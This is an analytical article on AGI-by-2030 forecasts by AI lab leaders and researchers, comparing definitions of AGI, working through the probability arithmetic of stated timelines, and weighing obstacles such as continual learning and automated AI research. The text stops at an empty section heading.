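# AGI by 2030: the forecasts of AI lab leaders and researchers, and the obstacles they name

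## What counts as AGI, and how to read a forecast of it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with the general abilities of a human mind, rather than one that plays a single game or predicts protein shapes. The people closest to the subject disagree widely about when it will arrive. In September 2026, around the launch of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists, "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. A month later, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, according to a profile in Mint, *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. The median researcher in large surveys gives a date in the 2040s or later.

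### One word, several thresholds

Part of the gap comes from the term "AGI". Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind and now its chief AGI scientist, suggested it around 2001 to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who was planning a book on the old dream of machines that can do many different things. In the Google DeepMind interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), Legg recalls that he meant it as the name of a field of study. People online then began to ask when AGI would arrive, using the term for a kind of machine that nobody had defined.

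Unknown to Legg, a writer on nanotechnology and security had used the term in 1997. The 1997 definition, which *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023) includes in its survey of the field, covered systems as complex as the human brain and usable in almost any industrial or military operation that needs human intelligence. Legg says other people expected AGI to be decades away and to transform society, so they defined it by that transformation, for instance by a jump in economic growth.

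The definitions that matter for the current forecasts come from a few texts. Hassabis gave his in an on-stage interview at Davos in January 2026, which Kantrowitz printed in full in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (2026). OpenAI's definition is in its Charter, a statement of principles that heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI" instead. He defined it in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and repeated the definition in a later one, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

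The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers use two milestones of their own, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, quotes the surveys' wording for HLMI in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes an intermediate standard, the abilities of a well-educated adult.

| Term | What the system must do | Physical skill? | Cost? | Level of the best humans? |
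|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, Hassabis (Kantrowitz) | Everything human cognition can do, including a new theory of physics or a new genre of art | Yes, with elite sport as the example | No | Yes |
| Minimal AGI, Legg (Google DeepMind) | "The kinds of cognitive things people can typically do" | No | No | No |
| Full AGI, Legg (Google DeepMind) | The whole range of human cognition, including new theories and great symphonies | No | No | Yes |
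| AGI, OpenAI's Charter | Outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", with high autonomy | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| Powerful AI, Amodei | Beat a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, use every tool of a remote worker, work alone for weeks, run as millions of copies | No body, though it can steer robots and laboratory equipment | No price, but 10 to 100 times human speed | Yes |
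| AGI, *A Definition of AGI* | Match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | No | No | No |
| HLMI, AI Impacts (Forethought) | Every task, unaided, better than human workers | Yes, since "every task" takes in manual ones | Yes, cheaper than workers | Unstated |
| Full automation of labour, AI Impacts | Every occupation, better than people | Yes | Yes, cheaper than people | Unstated |

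Hassabis deliberately sets the bar for AGI at the top of the human range. The system must be able to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, not just prove an existing one. When Kantrowitz objected that many people would call such a machine superintelligent, Hassabis answered that Einstein and Feynman came up with such ideas using human brains, so the ability is human-level by definition. He reserves "superintelligence" for what no human could do, such as thinking in fourteen dimensions.

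Legg's argument for a lower bar is also a good one. We credit ordinary people with general intelligence, and they do not invent theories of physics, so a test that most of them would fail cannot be the minimum. But his test makes minimal AGI harder to reach than it sounds. The system first attempts perhaps thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. If it passes, a team of people with full access to its internals gets a month or two to look for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. Legg counts the system as AGI only if they find none.

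A system could therefore outdo mathematicians and still fall short of minimal AGI. In December 2025, Legg gave the examples of models that speak about 150 languages but struggle to count the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. The definition in OpenAI's Charter covers only "most" economically valuable work, so a system with odd failures like these might meet it and still fail Legg's battery of tests.

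Business Standard fairly splits the Charter's definition into breadth (many kinds of work) and autonomy (no human directing each step), but neither half comes with a measure. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages, and a system could qualify by one measure and not another. It is also unclear whether manual work counts, or which humans the system must outperform. Brockman's remark depends on this threshold, and Business Standard notes that OpenAI's launch materials contain no formal claim to have reached it. Days earlier, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

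The survey milestones include a condition on price, which the laboratory leaders mostly leave out. Legg gives plumbing as an example of a relatively safe job. He expects robots to lag behind even if AI masters cognitive work quickly, and he expects it to take quite a while longer before a robot that can do the plumbing costs less than a human plumber. Someone who agrees with this can, without contradiction, expect AGI in Legg's sense by 2030 and HLMI much later.

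Legg had written that AGI, meaning "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people typically do, was not far off. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field's present methods, calls this a subtle redefinition that moves the goalposts from where he and Legg had publicly put them the year before. The charge is a useful warning not to picture Einstein when a forecast is about minimal AGI. It applies less to Legg's fuller statement, which dates minimal and full AGI separately. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gives even odds on minimal AGI by 2028 and puts full AGI three to six years after that.

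Legg reports that when he questions people whose dates differ from his, he often finds that they mean something else by AGI. But forecasters can also disagree widely when they are predicting the same event. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, three forecasters gave their median estimates of how long it would take until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said 4 years, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy said 13, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch said 40.

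### How today's models learn, and when they stop

Hassabis calls learning "almost a defining feature" of AGI, and several of the obstacles forecasters name concern it. Understanding these obstacles requires knowing roughly how developers make current models.

A large language model is a neural network, essentially a huge collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn input text into output text. Training sets the weights in two phases. In the first, pre-training, a program has the network predict the next fragment of a text, then adjusts the weights to make the correct fragment slightly more probable. It repeats this across an enormous body of writing. In the second, post-training, developers adjust the weights further using examples of good answers, people's ratings, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the approaches that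 worked more likely.

Reinforcement learning is easiest where a program can check the result. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord credits this kind of training with the recent large advances in mathematics and coding. A program can't check the results of most other activities in this way. Ord suggests that an AI would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run one well by the same method.

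After the developer releases the model, its weights stay fixed in ordinary use. It can take in new information only through its context window, the text it can consider at one time, including the conversation so far, documents, search results and its own working. It may learn the rules of a newly invented card game this way, but it loses them when the text leaves the window, because its weights haven't changed. Software can save notes and feed them back to the model later. This helps, but the model has to reread the notes each time, and its underlying skill does not improve.

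Legg calls trained models "relatively static objects" but says this is starting to shift. Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that researchers want a technique that changes the model itself over time, and that nobody had found one. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) lists the same gap among the unsolved problems. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. It matters even for minimal AGI because it is so ordinary in people. Employers, for example, expect a new recruit to learn the job over some months.

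### What a forecast implies about 2030

Any forecast of AGI rests on a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to AGI arriving in each future year and to it never arriving. F(t) is the probability that AGI has arrived by the end of year t, so it never falls as t increases. The probability of AGI by 2030 is F(2030), and the usual ways of stating a forecast give different amounts of information about it.

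**A probability by a date** gives one point on the curve. If Legg puts F(2028) for minimal AGI at 50%, then his F(2030) for minimal AGI is at least 50%. This gives only an upper limit for full AGI, which can be no more probable by 2030 than minimal AGI because any system that meets the higher bar also meets the lower one. A probability can also be stated in words. OpenAI's Charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI and start assisting it, and suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a trigger.

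A forecast that AGI "could" arrive by some year commits the forecaster to very little. Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and could also take much longer, which commits him to little more than a probability above zero for 2026. Ord lists forecasting what "could" happen, instead of what will, among the mistakes he most often sees.

**A median date** is the year in which F reaches 50%. If the median is later than 2030, F(2030) could be any value below 50%. People also confuse the median with other summaries. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out that a "two-year AGI timeline" might refer to a median or a mean. It also points out that a plain mean fails for anyone who thinks AGI might never arrive, because an infinite wait makes the average infinite or undefined. The mean has to be taken over only the cases in which AGI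 does arrive.

One commenter there thinks in terms of the mode, the single most likely year, which tends to fall earlier than the median. Kokotajlo's more recent forecast, which Ord reproduces, shows the difference. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

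Two people can even agree on the median and disagree completely about 2030. Suppose that at the end of 2026 Anna and Ben both name the end of 2035, nine years off. Anna is 80% confident that the wait will last between 6 and 13.5 years, which is nine divided and multiplied by 1.5. Ben's 80% range is nine divided and multiplied by 4, so 2.25 to 36 years. Suppose too that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, which yields the long right-hand tail that Ord finds in most such forecasts. The chance that the wait lasts at most t years is then

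Φ( ln(t/9) / σ ), with σ = ln(k) / 1.28,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and k is the factor 1.5 or 4. That makes σ about 0.316 for Anna and 1.08 for Ben. The end of 2030 is four years off, and ln(4/9) is −0.81. Anna's chance of AGI by 2030 comes to Φ(−2.56), or about 0.5%. Ben's comes to Φ(−0.75), or about 23%. Ben also gives an 18% chance that AGI will still not have arrived by the end of 2050, where Anna gives about 0.1%.

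Ord's forecast is like Ben's. He forecasts transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that doubles the pace of science and technology. His median is 2038, his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100, and he gives about a 1 in 5 chance of it arriving within five years of 2026. These figures imply a chance of roughly 10% to 20% by the end of 2030. A headline that reported only medians would make Anna seem more bullish than Ben.

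**A conditional forecast** holds only if something else is true, for example that AGI arrives before 2100 or that nobody deliberately slows development. To get back to a plain probability one needs the chance of the condition, C:

P(by 2030) = P(by 2030 | C) × P(C) + P(by 2030 | not C) × P(not C).

If C is "AGI arrives before 2100", the second term is zero. A forecaster who gives C an 80% chance, and whose median is 2040 if C holds, is giving AGI a 40% chance by 2040. Her unconditional median is later, when the conditional curve reaches 62.5%. If C is "nobody slows development", the second term is harder to estimate and the condition itself is in doubt. Hindustan Times reports that around Astra's launch, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company must be ready to scale up its models more slowly, or to stop, if it can no longer trust its safety measures and monitoring.

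Lab leaders seem to prefer forecasts that give **a range**, the form least informative about probability. Hassabis's "two to three years", counted from October 2026, ends in October 2029. This suggests that he thinks AGI by 2030 is more likely than not, but a probability of either 55% or 95% would be consistent with his forecast.

The same goes for his earlier phrase, "2030 plus or minus a year", from a Stanford talk quoted in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026). Unlike in a physics paper, "plus or minus" in a talk has no convention for how often the true value should fall inside the limits. If we centre a bell curve on the middle of 2030 and read the phrase as a 90% interval, the chance that AGI comes after mid-2031 is 5%. If we read it as a 50% interval, that chance is 25%. "By 2030" is also ambiguous, since it can mean before the year begins or before it ends. On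 the 90% reading, Hassabis would be giving AGI about a 21% chance of arriving before 2030 begins and about a 79% chance of arriving before it ends.

Marcus contrasts the Stanford remark with the "five to ten years" that Hassabis had given at Davos a few months earlier, and treats the two as the views of two different men. Without confidence levels, the ranges can't show how far apart those views are, because a single broad distribution could fit both. Hassabis has since told his profiler that he is "updating nearer and nearer", so his forecast has moved, but nobody can calculate from the ranges by how many percentage points.

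## Google DeepMind's leaders on AGI by 2030 and what is missing

Demis Hassabis ran Google DeepMind until August 2026 and made all but the latest of his forecasts in that role. He is now chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and chairs DeepMind's board. Exame (2026) reports that he no longer manages the laboratory day to day but still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu now heads the laboratory, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

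### Hassabis's dates

In March 2025 Hassabis told NBC News that AGI would probably arrive in "five to 10 years". Fortune (2025) noted that this put 2030 at the early end. That July he gave his clearest forecast, a 50% chance by 2030, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). To check whether a system was AGI, he would use a test much like Legg's, but with a few hundred of the world's top experts looking for flaws.

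Around the turn of the year, Hassabis was again forecasting AGI in five to ten years. By April 2026 he was saying "like 2030 or something like this", in Y Combinator's *How to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). He then gave a narrower range in a talk at Stanford's business school, and Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO* quotes the passage. The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026) dates the talk to the Friday before 29 May. He gave the same range in an interview from about the same time, summarised in Kostov's *Google DeepMind CEO, Demis Hassabis, on AGI by 2030*.

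| When and where | Forecast | Years implied | A probability? | What AGI means there | Missing pieces named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Lex Fridman Podcast | "50% chance" in the next five years, "so by 2030 let's say" | Median of 2030 | Yes | Matching the brain's cognitive functions, with no weak spots | Consistency, true invention and creativity |
| December 2025, to Axios, in Tom's Guide; January 2026, at Davos, in Kantrowitz | Five to ten years | About 2031 to 2036 | No | At Davos, all human cognition plus physical intelligence | At Davos, continual learning, memory, more efficient context windows, long-term reasoning and planning, world models, creativity, robotics |
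| April 2026, Y Combinator | "Like 2030 or something like this" | About 2030 | No | — | Continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory |
| May 2026, Stanford, in Business Chief | "Maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 | No | "This next version of really general artificial intelligence" | In the interview Kostov summarises, world physics, memory, consistency, continual learning |
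| October 2026, Wall Street Journal profile, in Mint | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | No | The full cognitive range of the human brain | Invention, by way of the Einstein test that Exame describes |

Only the July 2025 figure is a probability. The AI Corner, a newsletter, reports that Hassabis also gave 50% odds of AGI by 2030 in another talk. In an April 2026 interview, he called the chance of AGI within five years "very good", according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

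The midpoint of the forecast range moved from the middle of 2033 in January 2026 to the spring of 2029 in October, a shift of more than four years. Measured from the July 2025 median, the shift is a year or two at most. The Davos forecast is the outlier, and the recent acceleration looks dramatic mainly because people compare it with that forecast.

### Legg's 2028

Shane Legg has held to 2028 for much longer. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by that year, as he had on his blog at the end of 2011, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. The forecast grew out of a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that Legg read in 2001. Kurzweil persuaded him that computing power and the world's supply of data would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. Legg assumed that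 nothing crazy would happen, such as a nuclear war, and said he would not be surprised if 2028 passed without AGI.

AIGazine describes a still earlier version, a chart from 2009 on which the most likely date fell in the mid-2020s and the expected value near 2028. It is a weak source, but the shape it describes shows that repeating a forecast for fifteen years is not the same as leaving it alone. Suppose that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, as it did for Anna and Ben, with the peak in 2025 and the mean in 2028. That curve gives about a 45% chance of AGI by September 2026 and about 60% by the end of 2028. Someone who held it, and learned nothing by September 2026 except that AGI had not arrived, would then give the remaining window

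(60 − 45) / (100 − 45) ≈ 27%.

That month Legg told the Financial Times that he was still "comfortable" with 50%, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He also said it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived. So either the progress he had seen roughly doubled the odds, or the target had become easier, or possibly both. The 2023 report refers to human-level AI, while since December 2025 the 50% has referred to minimal AGI.

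In late November 2026 Legg raised his estimate of the chance of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. "By 2028" can mean a deadline a year later than "before 2028". A 65% chance implies about an 8% chance of arrival in each remaining month if the deadline is the end of 2027, but only about 4% if it is the end of 2028.

Inc. Russia reports the change alongside a series of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics that month, not all of which had been independently checked. Even if they all hold up, they are odd evidence for minimal AGI, because a system can outperform mathematicians and still fall short of it.

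Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts no longer agree closely. If minimal AGI comes in 2028, Legg's gap of three to six years puts full AGI between 2031 and 2034, well within the range Hassabis gave at Davos. But by October Hassabis expected AI to match the full range of human cognition in 2028 or 2029, about when Legg had expected it to match a typical person's.

### Present methods, plus one or two discoveries

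Hassabis thinks today's large models will be part of AGI. In the April interview, also transcribed in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, he said it made no sense to him that they might turn out to be a dead end in a couple of years. He had told Kantrowitz that the only debate in his mind was whether they are "a key component or the only component". He contrasted this with the view of AI researcher Yann LeCun, who he said thinks they are a dead end.

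On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he saw room to scale up pre-training, post-training and the computing a model uses while it works on an answer. He was not very worried about running out of human writing to train on, because he thought there was already enough real data to build simulations that generate more data of the right kind.

He has become more doubtful that scaling alone will be enough. In July 2025 he called it "kind of 50/50" whether AGI needs new ideas, and said that about half of DeepMind's resources went on them while the company also scaled existing methods as hard as it could. By January 2026 he leaned towards needing "one or two" big innovations. According to The AI Corner, he means something on the scale of the transformer (the network design behind current language models) or the reinforcement learning behind the Go-playing system AlphaGo. He backs his own colleagues to make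 such a discovery because he roughly estimates that 80 to 90% of the breakthroughs underlying modern AI came from DeepMind and Google's other research groups.

DeepMind already has partial versions of some of the missing pieces. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned games from scratch, and a related system kept learning on top of what it knew. Hassabis would like to combine these methods with large models, though he told Kantrowitz that games are far easier than "the messy real world". He sees video generators as an early form of world model, an internal representation of how objects behave and what causes what. A generator must have learned something about how liquids move to produce twenty convincing seconds of liquid being poured. He thinks a system needs this kind of understanding to plan over years, as a student does when spending four years on a degree to get a better job.

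Hassabis said in July 2025 that nobody had a system that had unequivocally made a leap as big as the invention of the transformer in 2017. He doubted that a system like AlphaEvolve could have invented the transformer. AlphaEvolve, which pairs language models with a search that mimics evolution, found faster ways to multiply matrices, but researchers had given it that exact goal.

His list of missing pieces has changed less than his dates. In July 2025 he said a finished system should be able to perform consistently and to invent. In 2026 he spoke more about the underlying mechanisms, and every list he gave included continual learning and memory. His April list also had long-term reasoning, while his May list had understanding of the physical world instead. These were short answers to different interviewers, so comparing them too closely would be a mistake, and an item he left out has not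 necessarily been solved. Neither spring list includes creativity, though it has remained part of his definition of AGI.

澎湃新闻 reports that in April he named compute as the biggest bottleneck. A shortage of compute differs from the other obstacles because it slows work on all of them. In November, a month after Hassabis's shortest forecast, Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind still listed continual learning, world models, decision-making and forming really new concepts among the limits of current models. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), which reports his essay, adds that researchers disagree about whether developing existing designs can remove these limits.

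### Has Hassabis given two timelines?

Marcus reads the Davos remark as a forecast of 2031 to 2036, prefers it to the Stanford one, and concludes that AGI will not arrive this decade. The two remarks could barely be consistent with a single view. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2029, 30% in 2029 or 2030, 25% in 2031, 30% from 2032 to 2035, and 10% later or never. "2029 to 2031" and "2031 to 2035" would then each have a 55% chance of being right.

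But this forecaster gives AGI only a 35% chance by the end of 2030, and Hassabis had said 50% six months before Davos. Marcus would have done better to compare that 50% with the range Hassabis gave at Davos. If the range was meant to cover the middle 80% of the probability, it implies about a 10% chance of AGI before 2031, and even if it was meant to cover only the middle half, the chance is 25%.

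The best explanation for the differences among Hassabis's dates is that he was forecasting different things. At Davos he required physical intelligence as well as cognition, and said robotics was "still way off" the standard of elite athletes. In July 2025 and October 2026 he spoke only of cognition. His description at Stanford was looser than either. Someone could reasonably expect a machine with the full range of human cognition around 2030 and one that also has physical intelligence some years later. This explains the Davos dates better than the five to ten years he gave NBC and Axios, because it is unclear whether he was including physical intelligence in those forecasts.

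He may also simply have changed his mind. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to progress in agents, systems that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. Forecasters should update on evidence like that, but "updating nearer and nearer" is slightly worrying, because a forecaster who expects the next revision to go the same way should make it now.

Tom's Guide also reports that he acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. This makes his tone a poor guide to his probabilities, though it doesn't show that he disbelieves his dates. Since July 2025 he has mostly conveyed his views through tone rather than stated probabilities. Marcus is right that the Davos and Stanford audiences would have left with quite different expectations, but the remarks are too imprecise to prove a contradiction.

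### Can five missing pieces arrive by 2030?

A sceptic could accept everything on Hassabis's list and still doubt such an early date. Some of the problems are decades old; researchers were already publishing on planning at several levels of detail in the early 1990s. His definition also requires every ability, so AGI would not arrive until the last one was achieved.

Five of the missing pieces are continual learning, memory, long-range reasoning, consistency and an understanding of the physical world. If they are independent and each has a chance p of being ready by the end of 2030, the chance that all five are ready is p⁵. For that to reach 50%, p must be about 87%, which is high for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. At a fairly optimistic 70% each, the chance of having all five is only about 17%. Adding creativity and compute raises the requirement to about 91% each for a 50%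 chance of having all seven.

Hassabis's forecast can be defended on the grounds that the five missing abilities may not require five independent discoveries. When he speaks of "one or two breakthroughs", he is in effect claiming that the gaps have only a few underlying causes. A method that let a model keep learning while in use might also supply much of the missing memory, and he expects world models to improve long-range planning. For a 50% chance overall, two independent discoveries would each need a 71% chance, while a single discovery would need only 50%.

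Other shared causes work more gradually. *Что будет после AGI* gives Genewein's estimate that effective compute for AI, which combines better chips, better algorithms and more spending, has grown at least tenfold a year for a decade. That growth helps with nearly every missing piece. According to Mint, Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that DeepMind has progressed faster recently because AI systems help build their successors. If such help speeds up research in general, it speeds up work on all five problems at once.

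A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 65% chance that some shared cause, such as a new learning method or much faster research, comes through in time. If it does, each piece has a 95% chance of being ready by 2030. If it doesn't, each has 40%. Within each case the pieces are independent. Then

P(all five) = 0.65 × 0.95⁵ + 0.35 × 0.40⁵ ≈ 0.503 + 0.004 ≈ 51%.

Each piece has an overall chance of 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.40, or about 76%. Five independent pieces at 76% would give a 25% chance of AGI, so the shared cause doubles that chance without making any one problem easier on average. Work on one piece can also slow work on another, for instance by competing for the same researchers and chips. But this can't much raise the chance required of each piece for a joint 50%, since 90% each is enough even in the worst case.

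Hassabis's own odds from July 2025 support a similar conclusion. He gave a 50% chance that scaling is enough for AGI, and a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. If we assume that AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 if scaling is enough, his overall forecast requires only a 20% chance if new ideas are needed, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. His forecast therefore depended less on new ideas arriving in time than it appears from the list. By January he leaned towards thinking that new ideas are needed. If we put the chance of that at 65% and keep the 80% and the overall 50% the same, the 20% has to rise to about 34%.

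Some of DeepMind's history supports him too. In the Stanford conversation, which McDowell (2026) introduces, he recalled that DeepMind's early system could not win a point at the video game Pong for months, and then began winning whole games. He said that when his team started working on predicting protein structures, most people thought it was at least 10 or 20 years off. He concludes that once something works a little, researchers can usually improve it quickly. But he also says he chose those problems partly because they had clear objectives, and most office work has none as clear.

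Shared causes therefore make a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 a reasonable estimate, though not an obvious one. They give much less support to a narrow range of dates. In the example above, the 35% of cases without the shared cause have about a 1% chance of AGI by 2030, and the model gives no reason to expect it soon after. Genewein also lists scarce high-quality data, diminishing returns from larger models and limits on physical infrastructure as obstacles to further scaling, and these could delay several pieces at once. A forecaster who relies on the pieces arriving together also has to allow for them all being late, which fits better with "50% by 2030" than with "plus or minus a year".

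## Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the argument from automated AI research

DeepMind's leaders mention AI's help in building new AI as one of several reasons to expect faster progress. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic rely on this reason much more. Both companies now publish figures on how much of their research their models do, and they expect the share to grow. Their leaders' statements about AGI itself are more uneven, and many are not forecasts.

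### Declarations, targets and odds

Greg Brockman closed a press briefing on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). He also said "I think we're there" but left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes this exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

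Brockman's claim is about the present, so we can compare it with the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which requires high autonomy across most economically valuable work. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a series on how its researchers use AI, reports that the company's agents in October completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This doesn't refute Brockman, because AI research is only one kind of work and is harder than most. But a system that fails more than half of such tasks is a poor fit for "high autonomy". Sam Altman's complaint that the term "AGI" is badly defined seems a better guide than Brockman's announcement.

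OpenAI also has a target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The September instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the company has met an earlier goal, an "automated research intern". The intern carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Meeting that goal on time is mild evidence that OpenAI can meet the next one. But a target has no probability attached, and companies often set targets they expect to miss about half the time. The planned researcher would also work "under human supervision", so OpenAI could build it on schedule and still be well short of AGI.

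Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given real odds. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he put about 30% on an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly 60% on this happening by the end of 2028. Mentat gives the same 60%. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, 2028 accounts for 30 of the 70 percentage points then remaining, a 43% chance for that year alone. If the yearly chance stayed the same through 2029 and 2030, the total by the end of 2030 would be

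1 − 0.40 × 0.57² ≈ 87%.

Clark does not make that extrapolation. He is forecasting a system that can design, train and test a successor, which is not the same as AGI. Such a system might still fail the occasional ordinary task, which would disqualify it under Legg's test.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, or considerably further off. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said he was about 90% confident that it would arrive within ten years, and had a hunch, which he put at about 50/50, that it would take only one to three. Taken literally, this means even odds by early 2029. Linear interpolation between that point and 90% in early 2036 gives about 61% by the end of 2030. Since powerful AI has to outperform Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, this forecast is bolder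 than Hassabis's 50% by 2030 was, at least for cognitive abilities.

Elon Musk, who founded xAI, gives dates but no probabilities. At Davos in January 2026 he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and would be by 2027 at the latest. He expected it to be smarter than all of humanity combined by about 2030 or 2031. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years, which would mean sometime between 2026 and 2034.

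### How automated research would bring AGI forward

Most AI research is a cycle in which a researcher has an idea, writes code to test it, runs the test on many chips, reads the results and decides what to try next. Models first became useful for writing the code. In *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

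The argument is that models will take over the rest of the cycle. A laboratory whose models do more of the work can test more ideas each month, so its next model is better or comes sooner, and that model can take over still more. Laboratories would then overcome the obstacles to AGI sooner. Finding a method for continual learning, for example, might take as many attempts as before but fewer years. Researchers call the process recursive self-improvement (RSI) when AI systems build their own successors, and an intelligence explosion if it leads to runaway progress. According to *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist, Google co-founder Sergey Brin also used the term in October, saying that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill".

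When AI automates only part of the research cycle, the work left to people limits the overall speed-up. If AI does a share *a* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 90% makes research 10 times as fast. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that the model does the work under human supervision. That share, as rated by Anthropic's own models, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Under the same formula, a 26% share makes research only 1.35 times as fast.

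The formula is crude, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, and the work it does lead still takes time. But it shows why people disagree so sharply about what comes next. The last tasks to be automated make the most difference, and the leaders' own companies say that people still do them. According to OpenAI's September account, people still choose what the research should aim at and which leads are worth following up, and they make the final call on enlarging a system, halting it or releasing it. Much of this depends on research taste, and some of the researchers quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) say the company's agents still lack it.

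Computing power is the other main bottleneck. An idea is of little use until somebody tests it, and the test needs chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe this:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If labour, which here includes AI labour, doubles without more chips, progress becomes only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. More chips also need more electricity, which Musk described at Davos as the limiting factor for AI. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* lists several limits on how quickly intelligence can achieve things, including slow real-world experiments, a lack of data, and human institutions.

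AI agents also need chips. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that in October the median OpenAI researcher's daily agent use was worth about $2,400 at the company's public prices, 62% more than in September. For the top tenth of users, the figure was about $23,000 a day. Much of this computing power could have gone to experiments.

AI could also speed up research a great deal without setting off an explosion. Suppose that each generation of models takes *g* times as much research as the one before, because the easy ideas have gone, and does research *h* times as fast. Each generation then takes *g*/*h* times as long to build as the last. If *g* is 2 and *h* is 1.6, research gets 60% faster with each generation, but the time between generations still lengthens, from six months to 7.5 and then 9.4. If *h* is 2.5 instead, it shrinks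 from six months to 4.8 and then 3.8, and an unlimited number of generations would fit into 6/(1 − 0.8) = 30 months if there were no physical limits.

Cunningham and others found in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) that these loops were not yet self-sustaining. In the example, this means *h* was still below *g*. Laboratories can keep progress going by adding chips and staff, as they have for years, but AI alone would not keep it accelerating.

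### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

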